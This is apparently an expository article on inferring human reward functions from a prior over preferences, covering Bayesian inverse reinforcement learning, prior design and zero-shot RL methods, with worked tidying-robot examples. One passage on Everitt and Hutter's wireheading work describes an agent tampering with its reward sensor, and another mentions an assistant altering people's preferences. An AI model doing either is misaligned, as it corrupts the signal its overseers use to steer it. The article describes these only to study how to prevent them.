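# Inferring human reward functions from a prior over possible preferences

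## Preferences as reward functions, and the scheme in outline

Inferring human reward functions from a prior over possible preferences is an approach to building AI systems that act for a person without knowing in advance what that person wants. The designers list things the person might want, give each a probability, and train the system to act well for each possibility. In use, the system watches or listens to the person and works out which possibility fits. The approach combines reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that collect reward, with Bayesian statistics, in which learning means revising probabilities as evidence comes in.

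### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. For a robot that tidies a study, a state is one arrangement of the books, cups and papers, together with the robot's position, and "pick up the cup" is an action. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so how the cup got on the floor doesn't matter. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation the agent might meet.

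So far nothing in the description makes a tidy room better than a wrecked one. The reward function does that. It is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number for how good it is, and here it stands in for a person's preferences. A reward function that the person might have is a candidate preference, written θ (theta). The tidying robot has two of them to deal with. The owner of the study may want everything tidied (call this person T) or may want the desk left alone (call this person D). Before the robot has observed anything, T has probability 0.6 and D has 0.4. The robot can do one of two things, with these rewards:

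| Robot's action | Owner is T (probability 0.6) | Owner is D (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy all | 10 | −20 |
| Tidy all but the desk | 6 | 8 |

The numbers show how strong each preference is, as well as how the outcomes rank. A ranking could show that D wants the desk left alone, but not that clearing D's desk is a disaster while leaving T's desk messy is a mild disappointment. A robot that has to risk one or the other needs to compare those losses, so both columns must use the same units.

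This use of numbers rests on the expected utility hypothesis. As Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) state it in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, if numbers can express how good each event is for someone, that person prefers the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the idea that human preferences have this form, pointing to values that people cannot place on a common scale and to preferences that people construct as they go.

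The robot's choice is over in one step. Most problems run for many, and there the agent maximises the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and the discount factor γ (gamma), a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. The value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. Adding up rewards like this is an assumption about what people want. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention someone collecting gold coins in a maze full of traps, for whom getting out is worth the logarithm of the number of coins and not getting out is worth nothing, so a fixed reward per coin would misdescribe that person's preferences.

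### From behaviour to probabilities

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose a cook is equally likely to be making an omelette or a salad, and starts by reaching for the eggs in 80% of omelettes and 20% of salads. If the cook starts by reaching for the eggs, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of that action, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the omelette and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the salad. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a probability of 0.8 for the omelette.

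The starting probabilities are the prior and the revised ones are the posterior. The 80% and the 20% come from the human model, which is the assumed probability of each human action given a candidate preference. In symbols:

P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) / P(action)

The final division only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. When the person acts again, the old posterior serves as the new prior. An action that is equally likely under T and D leaves the robot's probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. A candidate preference with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the person does.

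Nothing in Bayes' rule supplies the human model. Designers have to assume one or learn one. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the person is trying to maximise reward, follows one unchanging policy, and takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

(They write α where this formula has β.) A person who chooses like this is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the person is more likely to take better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, so the person's choices give no evidence about their preferences. As β grows, the person takes the best action almost every time. So β expresses how far the designers trust the person to choose well. If real people make mistakes that no value of β captures, the update can move the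 probabilities towards the wrong candidate.

Ramachandran and Amir also explain why an assistant should keep a whole distribution over reward functions, not just the one that fits best. Behaviour usually contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In their toy world of four states, the observed policy makes equal sense whether the person values state 1, state 2 or state 3.

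### The scheme in three steps

The designers specify a prior over candidate preferences and train an agent to maximise reward under each candidate. At test time, when the system meets an actual person, it observes, updates its probabilities and acts.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed a very similar scheme in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. Their user picks a goal from a finite list, such as the dishes a cook could be making or the folders a computer user could be looking for. The assistant sees the world and the user's actions but not the goal. Fern and colleagues treat this as a set of ordinary decision problems with the same states, one for each goal, where the assistant doesn't know which problem it is in. Nothing is hidden once the goal is fixed, so they can solve each problem separately before deployment, calculating how good every possible assistant action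 would be if that goal were the true one. The calculation includes the user's reaction, because the assistant's next state depends on what the user does after the assistant acts. In use, the assistant updates the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule after each user action. It then scores each of its options, including doing nothing, by its average value across the goals, weighted by their probabilities.

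Solving a separate problem for each candidate works for T and D, or for a modest list of folders, but it doesn't work when preferences vary continuously. The usual choice then is a reward-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes a description of the reward function as an extra input and acts to maximise that reward. This description, called the reward encoding and written z, is a short vector of numbers. For the tidying robot, z could be a single number, such as 0 for T and 1 for D. In each round of training, the designers draw a candidate from the prior, give the policy the matching z, and compute the rewards from that candidate. The trained policy can tidy for either owner, given the right z. Finding the right z is a separate step, done once there is a person to observe.

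In training, the designers chose θ and can therefore score every action, but a real owner supplies no scoring rule, so the robot has to rely on evidence. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that computes a posterior over a person's goals from both actions and utterances. The paper also warns that an assistant that counts its own past behaviour as evidence may conclude, from having been idle so far, that the person must want something that needs no help. The remedy is to treat the assistant's actions as outside interventions, which change the world but carry no information about the goal.

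### Why not write down one reward

A single fixed reward would be much simpler and may be enough for a task on which all users agree, but it fails when the same robot goes to both T and D. A robot trained only on T's rewards will clear D's desk, and better training will make it clear the desk faster. Watching D will not help, because nothing in the robot's policy depends on which owner it has. Owners could write their own reward functions, but they may write something other than what they mean. Inverse reward design addresses this problem by treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one.

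Another option is to copy what the person does. Ramachandran and Amir prefer to learn the reward, arguing that it describes the task more compactly and still applies when the surroundings change. If someone rearranges the study, the robot can compute a new policy from the same preference, whereas a memorised routine may make it hit a bookcase. Learning the reward can also allow the robot to do better than the person. In their experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis accurately recovered preferences from agents that pursued them poorly, then computed policies that served those preferences better than the agents' own behaviour had.

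The scheme appeals to developers because they don't have to script the helpful action for each situation. Fern and colleagues say developers must instead supply a list of possible goals, along with models of the setting and the user or some way of learning those models. They had no method for learning the list of goals, since an assistant can observe actions but not goals. They thought a designer could often write a list that was useful even though it was incomplete. That seems right for folders on a computer, but it is much harder to write a list that covers whatever a person might care about.

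### Where the pieces come from

The parts of the scheme come from separate literatures. The hidden goal comes from work on computer assistants. A 2007 conference paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, with the same title as the 2014 article, made the user's unobserved goal the hidden part of the state, and Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named such problems hidden-goal Markov decision processes (MDPs). Fern and colleagues tested their assistant on a small scale, in two game-like environments and on folder navigation, and it substantially reduced the user's effort in all three.

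*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) uses the same hidden-goal structure for a robot that shares control with a human operator and infers the operator's goal from the operator's actions. *NOPA* (2023) uses it for a helper that assists a person around the house. The helper's expected reward is the probability, given the person's actions so far, that the current state of the house satisfies the person's goal, minus a penalty for the helper's own action.

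The inference step is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour, which Stuart Russell posed in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir added a prior and a posterior over reward functions. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis then used a joint prior on reward functions and policies, so that their method also infers how well the person acts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015) describes the general approach as starting with a prior on utility functions and some observed choices, then inverting a model of optimal decision-making. In all of this work, the person is only trying to do the task. Assistance games treat the person and the assistant as two players with the same reward function, which only the person knows, so the person may also act to teach the assistant.

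The idea of training a single policy on many rewards comes from multi-task reinforcement learning, where the aim was to make the policy versatile and a human operator described the task. The scheme trains the policy in the same way but uses an inferred description of the task instead.

In the most ambitious versions, several writers on online AI alignment forums have proposed training an assistant in simulation to infer preferences. The designers would draw a preference at random, simulate a world containing an agent that pursues it imperfectly, let the assistant observe that agent, and score the assistant by the preference they drew. After enough rounds, they would present the assistant with a real person. One variant scores the assistant by the preferences the simulated agent had at the start, so the assistant gains nothing by altering them.

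Critics on the same forums answered that the simulated agents would have to look human to the assistant, which is hard to achieve. An assistant can recognise that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it cannot solve one the way a person does, so it would notice that simulated people who lack the ability are fake. The objection is weaker now that language models can imitate people at length, though imitating what people say is still far from simulating how they live.

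*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a forum proposal from August 2022, does not use the simulated training population. It proposes inferring one person's utility function from an AI system's learned model of the world, then having the system search directly for actions that score well on that function. A utility function is considered more probable the simpler it is and the less often a randomly drawn policy would score higher on it than the person does. The three contributors got a very small version running, with short lists of utility functions, policies and environments. One of them concluded that specifying the correct priors, especially the one over utility functions, was a big issue for the whole approach.

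## How to specify a prior over possible preferences

To specify a prior, designers decide which reward functions to count as possible and how much probability to give each one. This is simple for the tidying robot, which has only two candidates, T at 0.6 and D at 0.4. Larger priors are harder to specify because even one room allows infinitely many reward functions, and nearly all of them describe things nobody has ever wanted.

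The prior is used in two ways, and the same distribution may not suit both. In training, it determines which rewards the agent practises on. Breadth matters most here, because practising on some strange rewards mostly just wastes effort, but an agent that never practises on rewards like its owner's will serve that owner badly. Once the agent meets its owner, the prior is the starting point for Bayes' rule, so its probabilities should match how common each preference is among real owners. Much of the recent mathematics of reward priors deals only with training.

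### Lists and weighted features

The simplest prior is a finite list of candidates θᵢ, each with a probability pᵢ, where the probabilities add up to 1. Designers can read through the list and argue about each entry, which is hard to do with other kinds of prior. But lists grow fast. If an owner may or may not want each of 20 objects left alone, the list has 2²⁰ entries, about a million, and more if it also includes how strongly the owner feels about each object.

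A more compact option is to choose some features of the world that people might care about and let the candidates differ only in the weights:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The function φ (phi) turns a state s into a list of feature values, and w is the list of weights. In the study, let φ₁ be 1 if the rest of the room is tidy and φ₂ be 1 if the desk is clear, and let each be 0 otherwise. Weights of (6, 4) for T and (8, −28) for D reproduce the robot's original rewards. For example, tidying everything for D gives 8 − 28 = −20. The prior is now a distribution over w, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve) for each weight. It also covers owners between T and D, such as one with weights (7, −1), who would slightly prefer the robot to leave the desk alone.

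A prior over w doesn't cover owners who care about something the features leave out. If no feature records whether the papers stay in order, no choice of w can express a wish to keep them in order. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) note in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that suitable features always exist for any single reward function, because designers can use the reward itself as the only feature and give it a weight of 1. It is harder to find one set of features that suits many preferences. When the features can't express a reward exactly, designers can use the weights that give the smallest average squared error from the true reward over a dataset of states. But a reward function can still have a small average error if it completely misses that the robot shreds a passport in one state out of 10,000.

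### Random reward functions

Designers who don't know which features matter can draw whole reward functions at random. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, analyzes this approach in zero-shot reinforcement learning, where an agent trains without a task and must then act well as soon as it receives a reward function. Training aims to maximize expected return, averaged over reward functions r drawn from a prior P(r). Ideally P(r) would match the tasks the agent will meet later, but these aren't known in advance, so Ollivier looks for priors that assume as little as possible and shows how to train for them directly.

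There are four of these priors. In the formulas, ρ(s) (rho) is the share of the training data in which the world is in state s, and E is an average over that data.

**White noise.** The rewards at different states have nothing to do with each other:

P(r) ∝ exp(−½ E[r(s)²])

With a finite number of states, this means drawing each r(s) separately from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ(s). A state that makes up a quarter of the data gets a reward with a standard deviation of 2, and a state that makes up 1% gets one with a standard deviation of 10. So even this very agnostic prior depends on how someone happened to collect the data.

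**Dirichlet-norm smoothness.** This prior adds a penalty for rewards that jump between one state and the next:

P(r) ∝ exp(−½ (E[(r(sₜ) − r(sₜ₊₁))²] + α E[r(s)²]))

The term with α, a small positive number, limits the size of a constant reward function, which the first term can't do because such a function has no jumps. If one step takes the study from "all tidy but the desk" to "all tidy", T's reward changes by 4 and D's by 28. The squared jumps are 16 and 784, so the prior makes D much less likely than T only because D gives the desk more weight.

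**Random goals.** The designers pick one state s\* from the data and reward only that:

r(s) = 1/ρ(s\*) if s = s\*, and 0 otherwise

Dividing by ρ(s\*) keeps the average reward over the data at 1. In a continuous space, the chance of hitting one exact point is usually zero, so with a plain reward of 1 every policy would have a value of zero.

**Scattered rewards.** The designers pick a number k, then k goal states s₁\*, …, sₖ\* from the data, and give each one a random weight wᵢ, which may be negative:

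r(s) = cₖ × (sum of wᵢ/ρ(sᵢ\*) over the goals i with sᵢ\* = s)

If the weights come from a standard Gaussian and cₖ = 1/√k, this prior tends to white noise as k grows. A short calculation makes this plausible. On average, kρ(s) of the goals land on state s, and each adds a term with variance 1/(kρ(s)²), so for every k the total variance is 1/ρ(s), as for white noise. The shape of the distribution changes with k. With a single goal, r(s) is nearly always 0 and occasionally very large, while with thousands of goals it is a sum of many small terms and looks Gaussian. Scattered rewards therefore range from a single state mattering to every state mattering independently.

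Some popular methods implicitly assume one of these priors. Successor features, a technique that predicts how much of each feature a policy will collect, summarises a reward function by its weights on the features and then treats the weighted sum as the whole reward. Ollivier proves that, for given features, this is optimal on average if rewards are white noise. It isn't optimal in general under the other priors, such as random goals.

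People's preferences don't look like white noise, since an owner who wants a cup on the shelf is also happy with the cup a centimetre to the left. This needn't matter if the only aim is to give the agent broad practice, but Ollivier finds that Gaussian priors have a problem there too. The problem arises for an agent that can reach any state and stay there, barely discounts the future, and encodes the reward as a single number z. Under any Gaussian prior, including the smooth one, the best such an agent can do is compare the rewards at two particular states and go to the better one, ignoring the rest of the reward function. Ollivier reads this as a mismatch between Gaussian priors and the tasks people care about, and suggests mixing them with the sparse priors (goals and scattered rewards). Mixing is easy because the trainer only has to choose a prior at random at each step, but it is unclear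 how far this solves the problem.

### A mixture in practice

Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, had already tried a mixture. Functional reward encoding compresses a sample of states and their rewards into an encoding z, on which the policy then depends. Its prior has three kinds of reward function in equal shares:

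- *Goal-reaching.* The agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches a goal state from the dataset.
- *Random linear.* The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state. Each weight is uniform between −1 and 1, but has a 90% chance of being set to zero, which favours simple functions.
- *Random small networks.* The reward is the output of a two-layer neural network with random weights and 32 hidden units, cut off at −1 and 1.

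The prior was meant to cover rewards that change abruptly (goals), rewards that change slowly (linear functions), and rewards in between. Completely random functions would have no pattern for an encoder to compress.

To test whether the variety helps, Frans and colleagues trained seven agents, one on each subset of the three, in a simulated maze where a four-legged robot has to walk. Every agent had the same training budget, so the agent trained on the full mixture saw only a third as many goal-reaching tasks as the agent trained on goals alone. In the tests, the robot had to reach a place, move in a given direction, collect rewards laid out by a noise generator, and follow a path. The total is the average of the four scores.

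| Rewards in training | Goals | Directions | Noise | Paths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
| Goals, linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| Goals, networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| Linear, networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Linear only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Goals only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
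| Networks only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |

The full mixture has the highest total, but it is tied with goals plus linear functions, since it leads by 0.4 and both totals have a standard deviation of about 7 across training runs. Adding the networks to those two improved scores on noise and paths but lowered them on goals and directions. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Frans and colleagues' conclusion that performance scales smoothly as the rewards become more diverse. It shows more clearly that agents do badly on tasks unlike anything in their prior. Agents that never trained on linear rewards scored between −6.6 and 6.6 on directions, while every agent that did scored at least 47.9.

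The best mixture therefore depends on the test tasks, which the researchers chose. Frans and colleagues call their choice of prior "somewhat ad hoc" and say it is unclear whether an optimal, general choice exists. Designers who know something about the tasks can build that knowledge into the prior, for instance by including random rewards that depend only on position or speed.

### Simplicity as a prior

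None of this helps much with the second job, where the prior has to say how plausible each preference is for a person. One very general answer is that simpler preferences are more plausible. The usual formula comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction:

P(u) ∝ 2^(−K(u))

Here u is a utility function and K(u) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so each extra bit halves the probability of u. The original theory concerns predictions rather than preferences, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses these weights for prediction, applying them to machines that model agents and their environments.

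The carry-over to preferences came with value learning. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that doesn't know its utility function and has to learn it from what it observes, scoring an outcome by its average utility:

sum over u of P(u | observations) × u(outcome)

The designer still has to supply P(u | observations), and one way to start is with a simplicity prior, which gives a preference lower probability the longer the program needed to specify it. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) proposes this prior for working out what any physical object "wants" in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The prior helps rule out explanations that fit the observations too closely. Suppose an owner leaves a sock on the stairs at 9:14. The preference "a sock at exactly this spot at 9:14" explains that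 perfectly, but its program has to specify the spot and the time, so its prior probability is tiny.

However, K depends on the programming language. If "tidy everything" takes 10 bits and "tidy everything but the desk" takes 13, T is 8 times as likely as D and gets a probability of 0.89. In a language with a short built-in command for leaving desks alone, D could be more likely. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) likewise defines the prior relative to a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. It also compares description length with a quite different measure of simplicity, roughly the number of parameters a model effectively uses. Switching languages can change K by at most the length of a translator program. This hardly matters with endless data, but a 20-bit translator can shift the odds by a factor of a million, and a household robot has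 to act before it has enough evidence to make up for that. There is also no general procedure for computing K, so any working system has to approximate it.

Human preferences may not be simple in this sense. People's wishes are full of exceptions, and each exception adds bits to their description. Simplicity also doesn't determine which parts of someone's behaviour come from preferences and which from bad planning, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows.

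*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) also uses the prior to stop an agent from tampering with its reward sensor. The agent learns the true utility function from a reward signal, so it has an incentive to make the sensor always read 1. To prevent this, the agent may take an action only if two predictions agree for each state the action could lead to: the reward it expects to see, and the reward it should expect given its prior over utility functions. If the sensor has been tampered with, the probability of seeing a 1 is 100%. But if there are ten possible rewards and the agent has no idea which states are good, the probability under the prior that the state deserves a 1 is only 10%. The predictions disagree, so the agent may not tamper with the sensor. This test works only if the predictions agree in every state where the sensor is intact, and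 a badly chosen prior would block harmless actions too. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify a suitable prior robustly.

### Preferences with no probability

If the prior gives the true preference zero probability, the robot can become confident in a wrong one, which can be worse than staying uncertain. Suppose the owner wants the desk clear but is sorting books on the floor and wants the piles left alone, which fits neither T nor D. The robot watches the owner put away five papers from the desk, and each of these actions has probability 0.5 under T and 0.1 under D. The odds of T against D start at 1.5 to 1 and grow fivefold with each paper, reaching about 4,700 to 1. The robot is now more than 99.9% sure of T, so it shelves the books.

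A very small prior is far less dangerous than zero. If the right candidate begins at one in a million and each observation favours it tenfold over the rest, it draws level after about six observations and leads by 100 to 1 after eight. So it makes sense to spread a little probability widely. (With a continuous prior, such as a Gaussian over w, every exact value has probability zero. The condition then is that every region around the true preference, however small, has some probability.)

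Designers could also add a "none of these" candidate, under which the person is equally likely to do anything. This would not have saved the books, because T predicts the clearing of a desk better than chance does, so the robot would still have settled on T. Every scheme also excludes some preferences. A prior over weighted features excludes preferences that depend on a missing feature, and Oesterheld notes that Solomonoff's prior gives zero probability to every utility function that no program can compute. The second exclusion seems unlikely to affect any real owner, but a missing feature easily could.

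### Equal weights are not neutral

When designers don't know which preference is more likely, they can give each the same probability, but the resulting prior depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If they list only T and D, each gets a probability of one half. If they split D into people who are protecting unfinished work and people who are protecting ornaments, T's probability falls to one third, even though the designers have learned nothing new about owners.

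Continuous priors have the same problem. Suppose the robot knows that clearing the desk will upset the owner, with a penalty between 1 and 100. If every penalty is equally likely, the chance of a penalty above 10 is about 91% and the average is 50.5. The designers might just as reasonably use a uniform prior over the logarithm of the penalty, which makes a penalty between 1 and 10 as likely as one between 10 and 100. The chance of a penalty above 10 is then 50% and the average is about 21.5. Both priors are "uniform", but a robot deciding whether to risk touching the desk would behave differently under each.

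### Different rewards, same behaviour

Many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, and a careless prior counts them as separate hypotheses. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing about which policy is best. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which adds a bonus based on some function h of the state:

r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Over a long run, the bonuses cancel except for −h at the first state, which no action can affect. For example, let h be 0 when a cup is on the floor and 5 when it is on the shelf, with γ = 0.9. Shelving the cup gives a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Each later step with the cup on the shelf gives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and these negative bonuses, discounted, add up to −4.5. The bonus therefore has no effect on what the best policy does, even though it looks like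 a preference for shelved cups.

Di Ventura and colleagues point out that such reward functions make any encoding of tasks ambiguous. They also distort the prior. If designers generate ten candidates at random, and nine produce the same behaviour as T and one the same behaviour as D, equal weights give T a probability of 0.9 only because more of the candidates are equivalent to it. It is better to group reward functions by the behaviour they produce, assign probability to the groups, and then choose a representative for each. The grouping has to cover every setting the robot will work in, because T and D would form a single group in a room without a desk.

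How finely to group reward functions also depends on the human model. Shaping doesn't change a Boltzmann-rational person's choices, because it shifts the value of every action in a given state by the same amount. Rescaling does change them, and doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. So a robot that watches someone choose very consistently can't tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

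That matters because scale doesn't affect the best policy for one candidate, but it can change which policy is best when the robot averages over several. As Oesterheld says, u and 2u represent the same preferences, but 2u counts for more in a sum. Giving every candidate a fixed range from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this, because it removes differences in how much is at stake. In the robot example, T would then give 1 to tidying everything and 0 to sparing the desk, and D the reverse. With probabilities of 0.6 for T and 0.4 for D, tidying everything would average 0.6 and sparing the desk 0.4. With the original rewards, tidying everything averages −2 and sparing the desk 6.8, because the gap between the two actions is much larger under D than under T. The designers can merge equivalent rewards when they assign probabilities, but they still have to decide how strong each preference is compared with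 the others, and they can't work that out from the best policy for each candidate.

### Learning the prior from other people

For these reasons, it is doubtful that anyone can write down a good prior over human preferences by reflection alone. The robot's prior could instead come from data on previous owners. If 30 of the last 50 owners were like T and 20 were like D, those frequencies would give the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

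Raw frequencies bring back the zero problem when data are scarce. After three owners who are all like T, the observed share of D is zero. A hierarchical model avoids this by treating the share itself as unknown. If every share is equally likely at first, three T's in a row move the expected share of T to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8, and D keeps 0.2. The same idea works for weighted features:

wᵢ ~ N(μ, Σ)

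Each person i has their own weights wᵢ, drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The designers infer μ and Σ from many people and use the resulting distribution as the prior for the next person. This is hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites earlier Bayesian methods that handle several tasks or several reward functions. In meta-learned versions, a neural network trains on many people's behaviour until it can infer a new person's preferences from a few observations. The prior is then implicit in the network's parameters, so it is hard to check which preferences it has ruled out.

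Unlike white noise, the matrix Σ can represent correlations between preferences. If owners who want their desk left alone usually also want their pinboard left alone, the robot can learn about the pinboard from what it learns about the desk. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) goes further and argues that human values have a rational structure that generates some values from others, so a system can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. On that view, a prior should contain reasons ("this person is in the middle of a project") as well as correlations, and simple utility functions have obscured this.

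Learned priors still depend on an assumption about how people act. If most people put off clearing their desks, and the human model treats this as a choice, the learned prior will favour D for everyone. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis relax the assumption with a joint prior over preferences and behaviour, but they still have to choose its form. Learned priors also depend on the sample. A blind owner may need every object to stay exactly where it is, and a prior learned from fifty sighted owners would give that preference a very low probability or leave it out.

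It seems best to write down the space of preferences by hand, as broadly as possible, and to learn the weights from people. Data about owners can correct a wrong probability but can't add a feature that nobody thought to record. Language models might help designers find such features, since their training text includes many complaints about cleaners, flatmates and lost papers. Designers could ask a model to list what owners might care about and estimate how common each preference is. The list is probably more useful than the estimates, because people write more about what annoys them than about what they take for granted. Designers could check the estimates by asking fifty owners, but would still need to reserve some probability for preferences the model failed to mention.

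## Training an agent for each possible preference, and how the agents differ

Once the designers have a prior, they need agents that can act on the preferences in it. The most direct approach is to train one agent for each candidate preference, much as Fern and colleagues solved a separate planning problem for each goal. For the tidying robot, the designers would train one agent on T's rewards and another on D's, and could test each separately.

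Training a separate agent for each candidate becomes impractical long before the list covers what real owners might want. At an hour of training each, agents for the million candidates in the 20-object example would take about 120 years of computer time, and continuous weights allow infinitely many more candidates. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, give the example of a kitchen robot that needs a different reward function for each cooking or cleaning job. Training agents separately also repeats work, since all million would have to learn how to lift a cup even though they differ only in where they put it.

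### One policy for many preferences

A reward-conditioned policy, π(a | s, z), replaces all these agents with one network that gives the probability of action a in state s given the reward encoding z. The network can learn once how to lift a cup and use that skill for every z. The designers can then switch owners by changing z, without further training. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the training data is often a fixed set of recorded steps (state, action, next state) without rewards, so the designers can compute rewards on the same recordings for T, D or anyone else.

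The hard part is deciding what z should contain. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, z is the state the agent has to reach, such as a picture of the tidy study. For reward functions in general, z could list the reward of every state, but even a small study has far too many possible arrangements to list. Successor features, forward-backward representations and functional reward encoding are three ways to make z shorter.

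### Successor features

André Barreto and colleagues introduced successor features in 2017. The method starts from the weighted features of the previous section, where the reward is r(s) = w·φ(s). For a policy π, the successor features are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect to collect:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the current state, a is the action the agent takes now, and π chooses every action after that. Suppose a policy gets the rest of the room tidy after one step and the desk clear after two, and the study then stays that way. With γ = 0.9, the entry for the room is 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9, and the entry for the desk is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1.

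Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of an action is the same weighted sum of these totals, w·ψ(s, a). The totals don't depend on the owner, so the designers can compute them once and use them to calculate the policy's value for any owner. In the robot's one-step choice, the totals are (1, 1) for tidying everything and (1, 0) for sparing the desk. The corresponding values are 10 and 6 with T's weights of (6, 4), and −20 and 8 with D's weights of (8, −28).

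Evaluating policies doesn't by itself produce a good one for a new owner, so Barreto and colleagues store several policies with their successor features. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. The result is at least as good as every stored policy, and it can be better, because the agent may follow one policy in the kitchen and another in the study. But the search takes longer as more policies are stored, and Di Ventura and colleagues show that the possible loss grows with the distance between the new owner's weights and the nearest stored weights.

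Universal successor features remove the search by making w an input. One network computes ψ(s, a, w), and the policy for w picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, w)·w. In training, the designers draw a w, take a recorded step from s to s′, and move ψ(s, a, w) towards this target:

φ(s) + γψ(s′, a′, w)

a′ is the action the current policy for w would take in s′. At test time, a regression finds the weights that best fit the new reward, and those weights are used as z.

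All this depends on the features. The designers need a separate method for learning them, and that method may preserve aspects of the world that don't matter for the rewards people later ask for. Di Ventura and colleagues call this problem "the curse of φ".

### Forward-backward representations

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed forward-backward representations in 2021 to avoid choosing the features first. The method predicts a policy's successor measure, which is the expected discounted number of visits to each future state s⁺. Multiplying each number by the reward at that state and adding the results gives the value of the action.

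A full table of visits would need an entry for every current state, action, future state and policy. The method replaces it with a product of two short vectors:

expected visits to s⁺ ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) × ρ(s⁺)

As before, ρ(s⁺) is the share of the training data in state s⁺. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the forward vector F as a summary of where the agent is likely to go, and the backward vector B as a summary of the possible routes to s⁺.

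Putting the product into the formula for the value shows where z comes from:

value = sum over s⁺ of F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺) r(s⁺) = F(s, a, z)·E[B(s⁺) r(s⁺)]

The average on the right contains everything about the reward that the agent needs, so the method uses it as the encoding, z = E[B(s) r(s)]. The policy then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. To compute z for a new owner, the designers sample states, multiply each state's backward vector by the reward in that state, and average the results.

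Training needs no reward function. The designers draw a z at random and adjust F and B until their predictions are consistent from one step to the next. The visits expected from the current state should equal any visit happening now plus γ times the visits expected from the next state. The method is circular because the policy for z depends on F, and F has to predict what that policy will do.

### Functional reward encoding

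Frans and colleagues drop the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum of features. They treat a reward function as something a network can recognise from examples:

1. Draw a reward function from their mixed prior.
2. Pick K states at random from the dataset and label each with its reward.
3. Feed the K pairs into a transformer that ignores their order and outputs z.
4. Have a second network, the decoder, predict the rewards of other states from z. Adjust both networks to reduce the error, with a penalty on how much information z carries.
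5. When the error stops falling, freeze the encoder. Then keep drawing rewards, encoding them, and training the policy to maximise each reward given its z.

The decoder has to predict rewards for states the encoder hasn't seen, so memorising the labels isn't enough and z has to capture the pattern in the rewards. Freezing the encoder keeps the meaning of z fixed while the policy learns.

In the 2024 tests, a four-legged robot moved through a maze, two simulated bodies (a walker and a cheetah) ran or reached poses, and a robot arm did kitchen tasks. Scores range from 0 to 100.

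| Tasks | Functional reward encoding | Forward-backward | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, all tasks | 52.8 | 25.8 | 11.8 |
| Walker, goals | 94 | 58 | 100 |
| Cheetah, goals | 58 | 1 | 0 |
| Walker, velocity | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Cheetah, velocity | 20 | 51 | 25 |
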